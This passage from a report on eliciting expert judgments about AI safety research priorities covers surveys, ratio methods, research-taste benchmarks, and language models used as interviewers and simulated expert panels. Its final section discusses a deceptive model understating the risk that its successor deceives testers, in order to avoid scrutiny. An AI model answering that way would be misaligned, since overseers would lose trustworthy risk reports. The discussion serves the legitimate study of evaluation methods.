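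Interviewers can ask for ratios to learn how much more a researcher values one project than another, which pairwise choices don't show. Suppose a researcher says that A is worth three times as much as B, that B is worth four times as much as C, and that A is worth five times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 12 times as much as C, which contradicts the third. Pairwise choices would not have revealed the contradiction, because preferring A to B, B to C, and A to C is consistent.

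An analyst can find the values that come closest to all her ratios $r_{ij}$ by minimising

$$\sum \left(\ln v_i - \ln v_j - \ln r_{ij}\right)^2$$

This makes A worth 6.7 times as much as C and B worth 3.0 times as much as C, which changes each of her answers by a factor of 1.34. Jonas Moss proposed a fuller statistical model for such data. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) notes that comparing two items is more concrete than saying what one of them is worth.

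But before reconciling her three contradictory answers, an interviewer should ask which one she would change. She may have been thinking about this year's results when she compared A with B, and about superintelligence when she compared A with C. Ratios also stop working when a project could do harm, as safety research might if it sped up dangerous capabilities. It makes no sense to say one project is worth three times as much as another whose value is negative.

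### A survey of 105 research areas

The most detailed ranking of technical safety research comes from ratings collected for *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, most of whom had published on those areas, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The report gives the response rate as 10.6%, but 53 out of 515 is 10.3%.

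Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that kills more than 100 people or does over $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25. The table shows the top four areas and some of those closest to alignment, with the number of raters in brackets.

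| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
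| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 39 | Getting models to report what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |

The top of the ranking could easily have been different. Only three people rated the importance of the winning area, and all three gave it a 5. If one more person had given it a 3, the area would have tied for fourth place. O'Brien and colleagues received 546 assessments, about five per area, and ask readers to treat the results as directional.

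The ranking omits 29 areas because fewer than three people had rated each one. These include methods for preventing concentrations of power and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed considered such automation one of the most urgent dangers. A funder who reads only the ranking could mistake an area's absence for a judgment that it lacks promise.

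Since respondents rated only the categories they had chosen, the ranking doesn't show that anybody prefers the first area to the sixtieth. The two areas may have had entirely different raters, one group generous and the other strict. An organiser could estimate how much the groups differ in strictness by having everyone rate the same five areas as well as their own. Respondents may also favour their own field, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether they did.

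The wording probably favored the areas near the top. Nine of the top 15 are about evaluation, detection or monitoring, where $10 million can easily produce something measurable within two years. A theory that might take ten years would get a low tractability score even from raters who thought it was the best hope of controlling superintelligence. Agreement is also a poor measure of how much an area would reduce the risk. A rater could strongly agree that two areas would each reduce it significantly, while believing that one would reduce it ten times as much as the other.

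Some averages hide sharp disagreement. Twelve people rated the importance of building AI systems that people can mathematically verify, and their ratings averaged 3.92 with a variance of 2.63. With that average, the variance could be that large only if at least one person gave the lowest rating, so the panel included both strong supporters and a strong sceptic. Interpretability was the most popular direction in McLean's interviews, but its parts ranked very differently in the survey. Checking and applying interpretability methods came 13th, while analysing features and circuits came 60th, with some of the widest disagreement.

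About half of the respondents worked at universities. Of those who gave their field, 84% named machine learning or computer science. At most ten people rated each technique in the category for scalable oversight and alignment, which includes debate, and some of them may not have been alignment researchers.

### An agenda for AI security

The research organisation RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, combined interviews with ratings. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe the procedure:

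1. They invited 30 experts to hour-long semi-structured interviews, and five took part. From their notes, the researchers drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
2. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society met in a workshop and suggested more projects. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 68.
3. The participants privately rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups.
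4. Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, rated the effort each project would take.
5. Two researchers searched for existing efforts of the same kind.

The workshop participants were experts in cybersecurity, AI policy and national security, so this was not a panel of alignment researchers either. But co-author Buck Shlegeris works on AI control, meaning methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Several of the projects also concern AI agents that turn against the people running them.

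Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the descriptions that participants had seen next to each number. They then calculated

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
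| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Hardware that protects a model while it runs | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing the security of AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Online library of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The conversion can change which projects rank highest. A 5 for importance counts ten times as much as a 4 here, compared with 1.25 times as much in the 2025 survey's promise score. Suppose four of the 14 participants give one project a 5 and the other ten give it a 2, while all 14 give a second project a 4. The first project's ordinary average is 2.9, well below the second's 4. After the conversion, the first scores 28.6 and the second scores 10.

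A steep scale makes sense if the best projects are many times more valuable than good ones, and it stops the average from hiding a minority's enthusiasm. But it also gives a lot of influence to anyone who gives many fives. An organiser can report the results with and without the steep scale and see which projects rank high in each.

Cost-effectiveness depends mostly on the denominator, because importance in the table varies by a factor of about five, while the denominator for the protective hardware is at least 400 times that for the online library. The library ranked first for cost-effectiveness even though its importance was lower than it would have been if everyone had rated it 4. Dividing by the number of existing efforts also treats them all as equally useful, so a project with nine weak predecessors loses 90% of its score, even if they failed for reasons that a tenth team could avoid.

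Irregular sells security assessments and could profit if governments and companies adopted some of the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The importance scores came from workshop participants' ratings, but the researchers wrote the first list of projects, merged similar ones and counted the existing efforts.

### One person, two answers

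Nuño Sempere's experiments tested whether each researcher's judgments were consistent. In the first, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers connected to effective altruism to compare 15 documents, ranging from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs with a sorting algorithm that needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons and prevents anyone from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

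The six participants ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. One participant rated the most valuable document about $10^{5}$ times as highly as the least valuable, while Gavin Leech's ratio was more than $10^{12}$. Leech defended his range by comparing the book *Superintelligence* with a wiki stub. He estimated that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue at least 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these gives $10^{11}$.

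Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons of neighbouring documents implied that one was worth $2 \times 100 \times 2 = 400$ times as much as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. Leech tried hard to be consistent and mostly was, yet one of his ratios was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

Each participant spent only an hour or two on the task, and some weren't sure what "value" meant. The definition matters when, for example, two teams would each have made the same discovery. Neither team's work has any counterfactual value, because the discovery would have happened without it, but the Shapley value, which divides credit for a joint result, would give each team half. One participant, Linch Zhang, had little intuition for counterfactual value and thought it depended on very specific events,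 such as whether one report had changed a particular funder's mind.

The second experiment was closer to alignment. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers who knew the field to value nine grants by their counterfactual effects. This time they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right ratio. After using the app, most valued the grants again with a tree of comparisons. They compared each grant with a typical one of its kind, then compared the typical grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.

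In many cases, the two ranges the same person gave for the same grant didn't overlap. If someone says a grant is worth 10 to 100 units and later says it is worth 500 to 1,000, at least one range must be wrong, and both are probably too narrow. The disagreement makes more sense if some people meant the grant's average value over everything that might have happened and others meant the value it actually had. Sempere didn't remember specifying which one to estimate.

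About a month later, participants discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 units of value among them. Sempere found that their new ranges mostly overlapped, but wide ranges can overlap even when people disagree. For one grant, all six final ranges included the values from 48 to 54. One ran from −16 to 54, so that person thought the grant might have done harm, while another ran from 41 to 124. A third ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other range.

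Sempere considers the convergence weak evidence of accuracy, since people may have shared knowledge or deferred to one another. A second group that estimated the value of the same grants without hearing the discussion would help show which happened.

For important decisions, Sempere prefers to spell out how a grant is supposed to help. In one example, he assumed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He also assumed that the Centre for the Governance of AI would raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points. Multiplying these numbers gives a 0.16% reduction in existential risk. Sempere got 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50% chance of success. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and adjusted one of them, he got 0.52%.

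Sempere wrote down the steps, so a reader can find the mistake, which would not be possible with only the figure "worth 71 units". The steps still end in a guess about a counterfactual. Sempere based the 5 points mainly on the centre's founder having since taken a senior job at DeepMind.

### Picking the better idea

Some judgments about research can be checked against a clear answer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods that published papers had compared and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks. They recruited five specialists for each of five topics, including alignment. The specialists read descriptions of the two methods without the results and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

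The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. An AI system that searched earlier papers and was trained on 6,000 older pairs was right on 29 (64.4%), but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. The system was right on about 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which suggests that the 45 were harder than most.

Wen and colleagues also looked at the most accurate specialist on each topic. These five people were right 60% of the time, but they were chosen after the scores were known, so luck would have raised the figure. If five people answered nine questions each by tossing coins, the best of them would get 69% right on average. The benchmark for chance is somewhat lower here because the specialists tended to agree with one another, but 60% is still not evidence that even the best specialists could do the task.

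The result should worry anyone who relies on quick expert judgments, but it doesn't show that research intuition is worthless. Researchers normally choose between ideas after weeks of reading and small trials, rather than after nine minutes. Published papers also exclude ideas that seemed so bad nobody tried them, and specialists may be good at spotting those. The study provides very little evidence about alignment in particular, since each topic had only five specialists and at most 12 pairs.

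### Research taste

Researchers call the skill behind such choices research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark tests experiment design and interpretation on eight problems that Jaffe and Sherburn chose themselves, including how to make a model resist hostile prompts.

Each participant, human or AI, described experiments in words. A separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back, so programming skill mattered little. Participants could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

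Taste was measured by the computing time needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 43% as much computing time as the best expert. Since the baseline was the best of several human attempts, the average expert would have done worse against the model.

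The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. To explore this habit with alignment researchers, an interviewer could show them a small improvement and ask what they would check before believing it.

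The participants also had a reliable score for every problem, which alignment researchers seldom have. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems and retested two older models. The multipliers fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for the better model, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. No experts attempted these versions, so it isn't known whether human taste declines less without a supplied score.

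Testing whether people choose well among their own ideas requires running the ideas they would have rejected. Kanke (2026) did this with AI agents in *rTaste*. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them, and Kanke then had other agents attempt all of them. The agents' first choices did better than random picks at matching the experiment that AI auditors valued most, but there was no evidence that they beat simply taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first. The study doesn't test human judgment, but its design would work for people. A lab could ask its researchers to rank ten cheap experiments, run all ten and see whether the top five were more useful than the bottom five.

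Kanke also describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues that did involve people. Experts who compared written proposals without knowing who had produced them rated AI models' ideas as more novel than human researchers'. When researchers carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared. A reviewer's opinion of a proposal may therefore be a poor guide to how the project will turn out.

A different approach treats the research community's own choices as the standard. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with the papers human researchers published in 2026. The agents' proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. This shows that the agents and the community chose differently, but it doesn't show that the community chose well. If all the human researchers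 overlooked a good idea, an agent that proposed it would get no credit.

Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to judge proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This makes it less likely that the agents had found neglected opportunities. However, the experts were predicting success rather than observing it, and they may share the community's blind spots. The study covered four fields, and alignment was not one of them.

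### From better scores to lower risk

Suppose an alignment researcher could always tell which of two lie detectors would score higher on next year's benchmarks. To know which one would do more to prevent a catastrophe, the researcher would also have to judge

- whether it will still work on far more capable models, including ones that try to fool it;
- whether AI companies will use it;
- whether anyone will act when it raises an alarm;
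- whether another method would have caught the problem anyway.

The detector with the higher benchmark score can easily be the worse one to pursue. If it has a 10% chance of working on much stronger models and another detector has a 30% chance, the second is probably the better choice, even if it scores lower on every benchmark today. A detector that relies on a shortcut in today's data could score well now but be unlikely to work on stronger models.

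Researchers' failure to predict benchmark results is a reason to have less confidence in their predictions about research agendas, which are much harder to make, but it doesn't prove that they can't make them. A researcher who can't pick the better of two methods might still judge correctly that at least one of 20 similar methods will succeed, just as an insurer can't say which house will burn down but can estimate how many will. The comparison is limited, though, because insurers have records of thousands of fires and alignment researchers have few finished agendas to learn from.

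Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes direct evaluation, which checks whether the research works, from what he calls eigen-evaluation, in which research counts as good because good researchers approve of it. He argues that only eigen-evaluation is available for research on aligning superintelligent AI, since nobody can yet test a method on a superintelligence. The name comes from a calculation that weights each person's approval by how much approval that person gets. Suppose six researchers approve only of one another's work, and three others do the same among themselves. The calculation gives all the weight to the group of six, whether or not its work is any good. An organiser who picks a panel by reputation can likewise favour the larger group regardless of the quality of its work.

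Some of the judgments behind a research priority can still be checked directly. A researcher who favours a detector can forecast how accurate it will be on next year's models and whether any large AI company will adopt it by 2028. A project's neglectedness is harder to observe, but a funder could estimate it with a lottery. If reviewers rate 40 proposals about equally, the funder could pay for 20 at random and find out two years later how many of the other 20 teams did the work anyway. If 15 did, most of the grants probably paid for research that would have happened without them.

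## Language models as interviewers and simulated experts

Interviews and expert panels are slow and expensive, so organisers have begun to use language models for parts of the work. A model can interview the experts, code the transcripts, or answer in the experts' place. The first two uses still tell the organiser what people think, but the third produces the model's own estimates, which need a separate justification.

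### Models that ask the questions

Anthropic (2025) tested its Anthropic Interviewer tool on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. The tool drafts an interview plan from the researchers' goals, and the researchers edit it. Anthropic's model Claude then interviews each person by text for 10–15 minutes, choosing follow-up questions as it goes. A researcher uses the tool to analyse the transcripts, and a separate AI program groups them by theme.

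About 97% of participants in Anthropic's interviews felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well, and 99% would recommend the format, but Anthropic had no human interviewers for comparison. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) treats ratings of this kind as evidence that people find AI interviews clear and comfortable, not that their answers are deep or accurate. People can also be satisfied with an inaccurate account of themselves. In Anthropic's interviews, 65% said they mainly worked with AI rather than having it do tasks for them, but an earlier analysis of conversations with Claude classified only 47% of tasks as collaborative. The two samples differed, which may explain part of the gap.

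In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison on a small scale. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or a small language model, and told each student which it was. Both interviewers followed the same guide and began by asking about a specific time when the student had needed help with their studies.

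The AI interviews took about as long as the human ones but contained more than twice as many questions and produced about 65% more text. Two coders rated the specificity of a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 and found no clear difference, but with so few students, the true difference could be as large as three-quarters of a point. An earlier write-up of the experiment, *AInterviewer* (2026), gives averages of 3.8 for the human interviewers and 3.5 for the AI.

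Only students in the AI group skipped questions, which they did 22 times, or about once every 30 questions. They may have skipped them because they had more questions to answer or because ignoring a machine feels less rude. Guven and colleagues also had to discard the first day's four AI interviews, in which the system repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview.

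The human interviewers had some training but weren't experts, so the study doesn't show how a model compares with someone who knows both interviewing and alignment. In the abandoned lie detector example, the interviewer made progress by noticing that the researcher's lab notes contradicted her account. A model with the same notes might notice the contradiction too, but neither the amount of text nor the specificity ratings would measure that skill.

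In a much larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that they were also more likely to stay in the job, which suggests that the AI interviews brought out useful information. However, technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review the notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Unlike busy alignment researchers, job applicants also have a strong reason to cooperate.

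There is less evidence about candour. The 450 human participants in *InterviewPlayground* (2026) rated how much they had disclosed, but all had talked to AI interviewers, so the ratings can't be compared with disclosure to human interviewers. For alignment researchers, who receives the transcript may matter most. Someone who works at OpenAI might not want to criticise the company in a conversation that runs on Anthropic's servers. Guven and colleagues avoided this problem by running their model on their own server.

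### Models that code the transcripts

Field and colleagues used Claude to sort their 25 interviews into categories for charts. They gave it each anonymised transcript in a separate session so that one interview couldn't influence how Claude read the next. For the chart on secrecy, they asked Claude to identify whether the participant expected AI companies to release models that can do AI research. Claude had to copy out the relevant passages and choose one of four codes: no clear position, internal use, uncertain, or public release. It also had to record whether the participant had stated the position or only implied it.

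A person can use the quotations to quickly check whether a passage supports its code, but not to find passages that Claude missed. The prompt also included the type of organisation the participant worked for, which is a weakness because the chart compared participants by employer. If Claude tended to code ambiguous answers from company researchers as expectations of secrecy, it could have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Leaving the employer out of the prompt would have removed most of this risk.

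To check the coding, two people would have to code the same transcripts independently, without seeing Claude's codes or the participants' employers. The organiser would then compare each pair of coders, allowing for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of transcripts on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the secrecy chart, the four codes covered 10, 6, 5 and 4 transcripts. Suppose a human coder used each code as often as Claude did and agreed with Claude on 19 of the 25 transcripts. Then $p_o$ would be 0.76, $p_e$ about 0.28, and kappa about 0.67. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.43 to 0.90, so the coding could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

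Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement. When Guven and colleagues' two coders rated whether answers were on topic, they agreed 93% of the time, but a similar chance-corrected measure was only 0.37 because almost every answer got the top rating. For specificity, it was 0.65, just below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. A model shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than people. If two people agree with each other at 0.65, a model that agrees with each of them at 0.65 does about as well as a third person would.

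An organiser has to make this check while the transcripts still exist. Field and colleagues promised to delete their transcripts, but Anthropic published its interviews with the participants' consent, so anyone can code them again.

### A Delphi panel without people

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models for every role in a Delphi study. A person only writes the question and supplies the evidence. A model then answers as five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, giving an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons each time. Between rounds, a model acting as mediator writes the anonymous summary that a human organiser would normally provide.

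The method is meant for risks that nobody can measure directly, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested it on known numbers. They took three benchmarks of hacking ability, hid one result at a time, and had the panel predict it from the remaining results and descriptions of the AI systems. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual results had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

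The highest correlations overstate the panel's skill. The BountyBench benchmark has three types of task with very different success rates, and guessing the average for each type already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panel's correlation averaged 0.71. The personas answered in only one round, so the benchmark tests don't measure whether exchanging reasons helps.

Lorenz and Fritz then withheld some of the information to see whether the estimates depended on it. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlations on the other two benchmarks were −0.22 and −0.40, compared with 0.97 and 0.92 with full information. Negative correlations can arise here because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, so a panel whose estimates stay near that average will underestimate the best systems. Most of the improvement with full information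 came from the systems' names, which suggests that the panel relied on information about those systems in the model's training data. That data would contain much less about an unpublished alignment experiment.

The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities. In SaferAI's pilot with hacking puzzles, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human group's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. But each group had only a handful of people, and if the second group was right, both the first group and GPT-5.1 were wrong. In a repeat of the 2018 ice-sheet study, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Agreement was best for quantities close to known figures and worst for distant extrapolations, which most questions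 about catastrophic AI risk require.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI compared the nine human experts in its ransomware study with five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each estimate, the model analysed the skills a benchmark task requires. It then proposed a range, criticised it for over- or underconfidence, and considered whether the result was realistic. Murray and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal gangs, were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

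These differences compound because the total risk is a product of several factors. If the personas' estimates for three factors are each half the human estimates and the rest match, their total is an eighth of the human total. For some levels of AI ability, the increase in damage estimated by the human experts was more than ten times the personas' estimate. The personas' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, and were sometimes inconsistent, with a more capable AI giving criminals less help.

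In two of the other attacks SaferAI modelled, the personas' estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 would reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to reasons the personas gave, such as AI tools misleading their users, and partly to the personas' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the starting data. Those ranges left out rare but very expensive attacks, which lowered the average. They warn that the risk totals based on personas may be too low.

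Lorenz and Fritz ran the ransomware questions again with their own panels. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's study.) The estimates of ransom payments were oddly low, and the written reasons showed why. The question was only about the size of payments, but four of the five personas in each panel had started by multiplying the briefing's 30% chance that a victim pays by its average payment of $550,000, which gives $165,000. Once Lorenz and Fritz made it explicit that the question was only about size, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median.

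A simulated panel can repeat its work more cheaply than a human panel could. But the error stood out because there were human answers to compare with, and a new question wouldn't have any. A safer use would be to test draft questions on a simulated panel before sending them to alignment researchers. If four out of five personas misread a question, some of the researchers probably will too.

### Speed, scarcity and forecasting skill

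A three-round Delphi with human experts usually takes three to four months, and organisers rarely have the money to repeat it when the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz updated GPT-5.1's ice-sheet estimates just by adding newer measurements to the briefing, which lowered the medians by 11–28%. Suitable experts are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give meaningful estimates.

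Language models have also become good forecasters. ForecastBench compares their forecasts with superforecasters' on topics such as economic data and current events. By mid-2026, the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. In a tournament that Metaculus ran in early 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

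Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that some questions meant to require judgment, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, mostly require looking up statistics, and that nobody has ruled out that the best systems mainly copy market prices. Even if parity with superforecasters is real, it applies to questions that are answered within months. Matching superforecasters doesn't make a model a good judge of extinction risk, since they haven't shown that they are good judges of it.

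### Five personas, one model

Adding human experts to a panel helps because their errors partly cancel out. If every pair of panel members has errors with correlation $\rho$, then $n$ members are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand are worth no more than 1.25.

Nobody knows the true correlation for questions about AI risk, but Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that personas add little variety. In one test, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 points. On the ransomware questions, different personas of the same model initially differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. A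 simulated panel can therefore converge almost completely without gaining any information. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models.

Personas also can't supply experience that nobody has written down. A microbiologist told Anthropic Interviewer about a bacterial strain that needs attention when the cells reach certain colours. The microbiologist said the differences "have to be seen to be understood" and that instructions for them are "seldom written down anywhere". A model playing an interpretability researcher can draw on published arguments, but not on the failed experiments that the researcher half remembers. Models that run experiments may develop some research taste of their own, but eliciting it doesn't show an organiser what the researchers think.

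Agreement with experts also doesn't establish accuracy, because a model that draws on the same papers may repeat the experts' mistakes. Workshop participants were divided between concern that simulated experts are new and poorly validated and a strong wish to find out whether they work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also points out that policymakers may distrust a model's estimate even if it is accurate, and favours combining models with human oversight. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, which uses simulated experts, so they had little incentive to exaggerate these doubts.

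### When a model judges systems like itself

Questions about AI risk can give a language model a conflict of interest that questions about ice sheets don't. Suppose an organiser asks a model how likely its successor is to deceive its testers, and the model answers 2%. An honest model might give that answer because the evidence supports it, and a deceptive one might give it to avoid scrutiny. If both would say 2%, the answer doesn't help the organiser tell which kind of model gave it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this problem "epistemic circularity" and expects it to get worse as models become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated. A model's answer could also be biased without any scheming if its developer trained it to sound reassuring about the developer's products.

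The studies of hacking don't show a consistent bias in AI's favour. SaferAI's Claude personas gave lower estimates than human experts of how much AI would help criminals, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher ones in Lorenz and Fritz's repeat of the pilot. Murray and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the model treating a benchmark made up of puzzles as weak evidence about real attacks. Both studies were about people misusing AI, so they provide little evidence about how a model would judge the danger of models like itself escaping human control.

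An organiser could test whether a model favours its own developer by giving it the same safety evidence twice, once with the developer's name attached and once with a rival's, and comparing its estimates. This test would miss a model that understates the danger of all AI systems equally. To detect that, the organiser needs questions with known answers, such as how often various models broke their instructions in experiments that haven't been published yet. Human experts who work for AI companies also have conflicts of interest, but an organiser can compare their answers with those of people who have no stake in the companies. There is no equivalent comparison group of language models, because they all belong to the class of systems being assessed.
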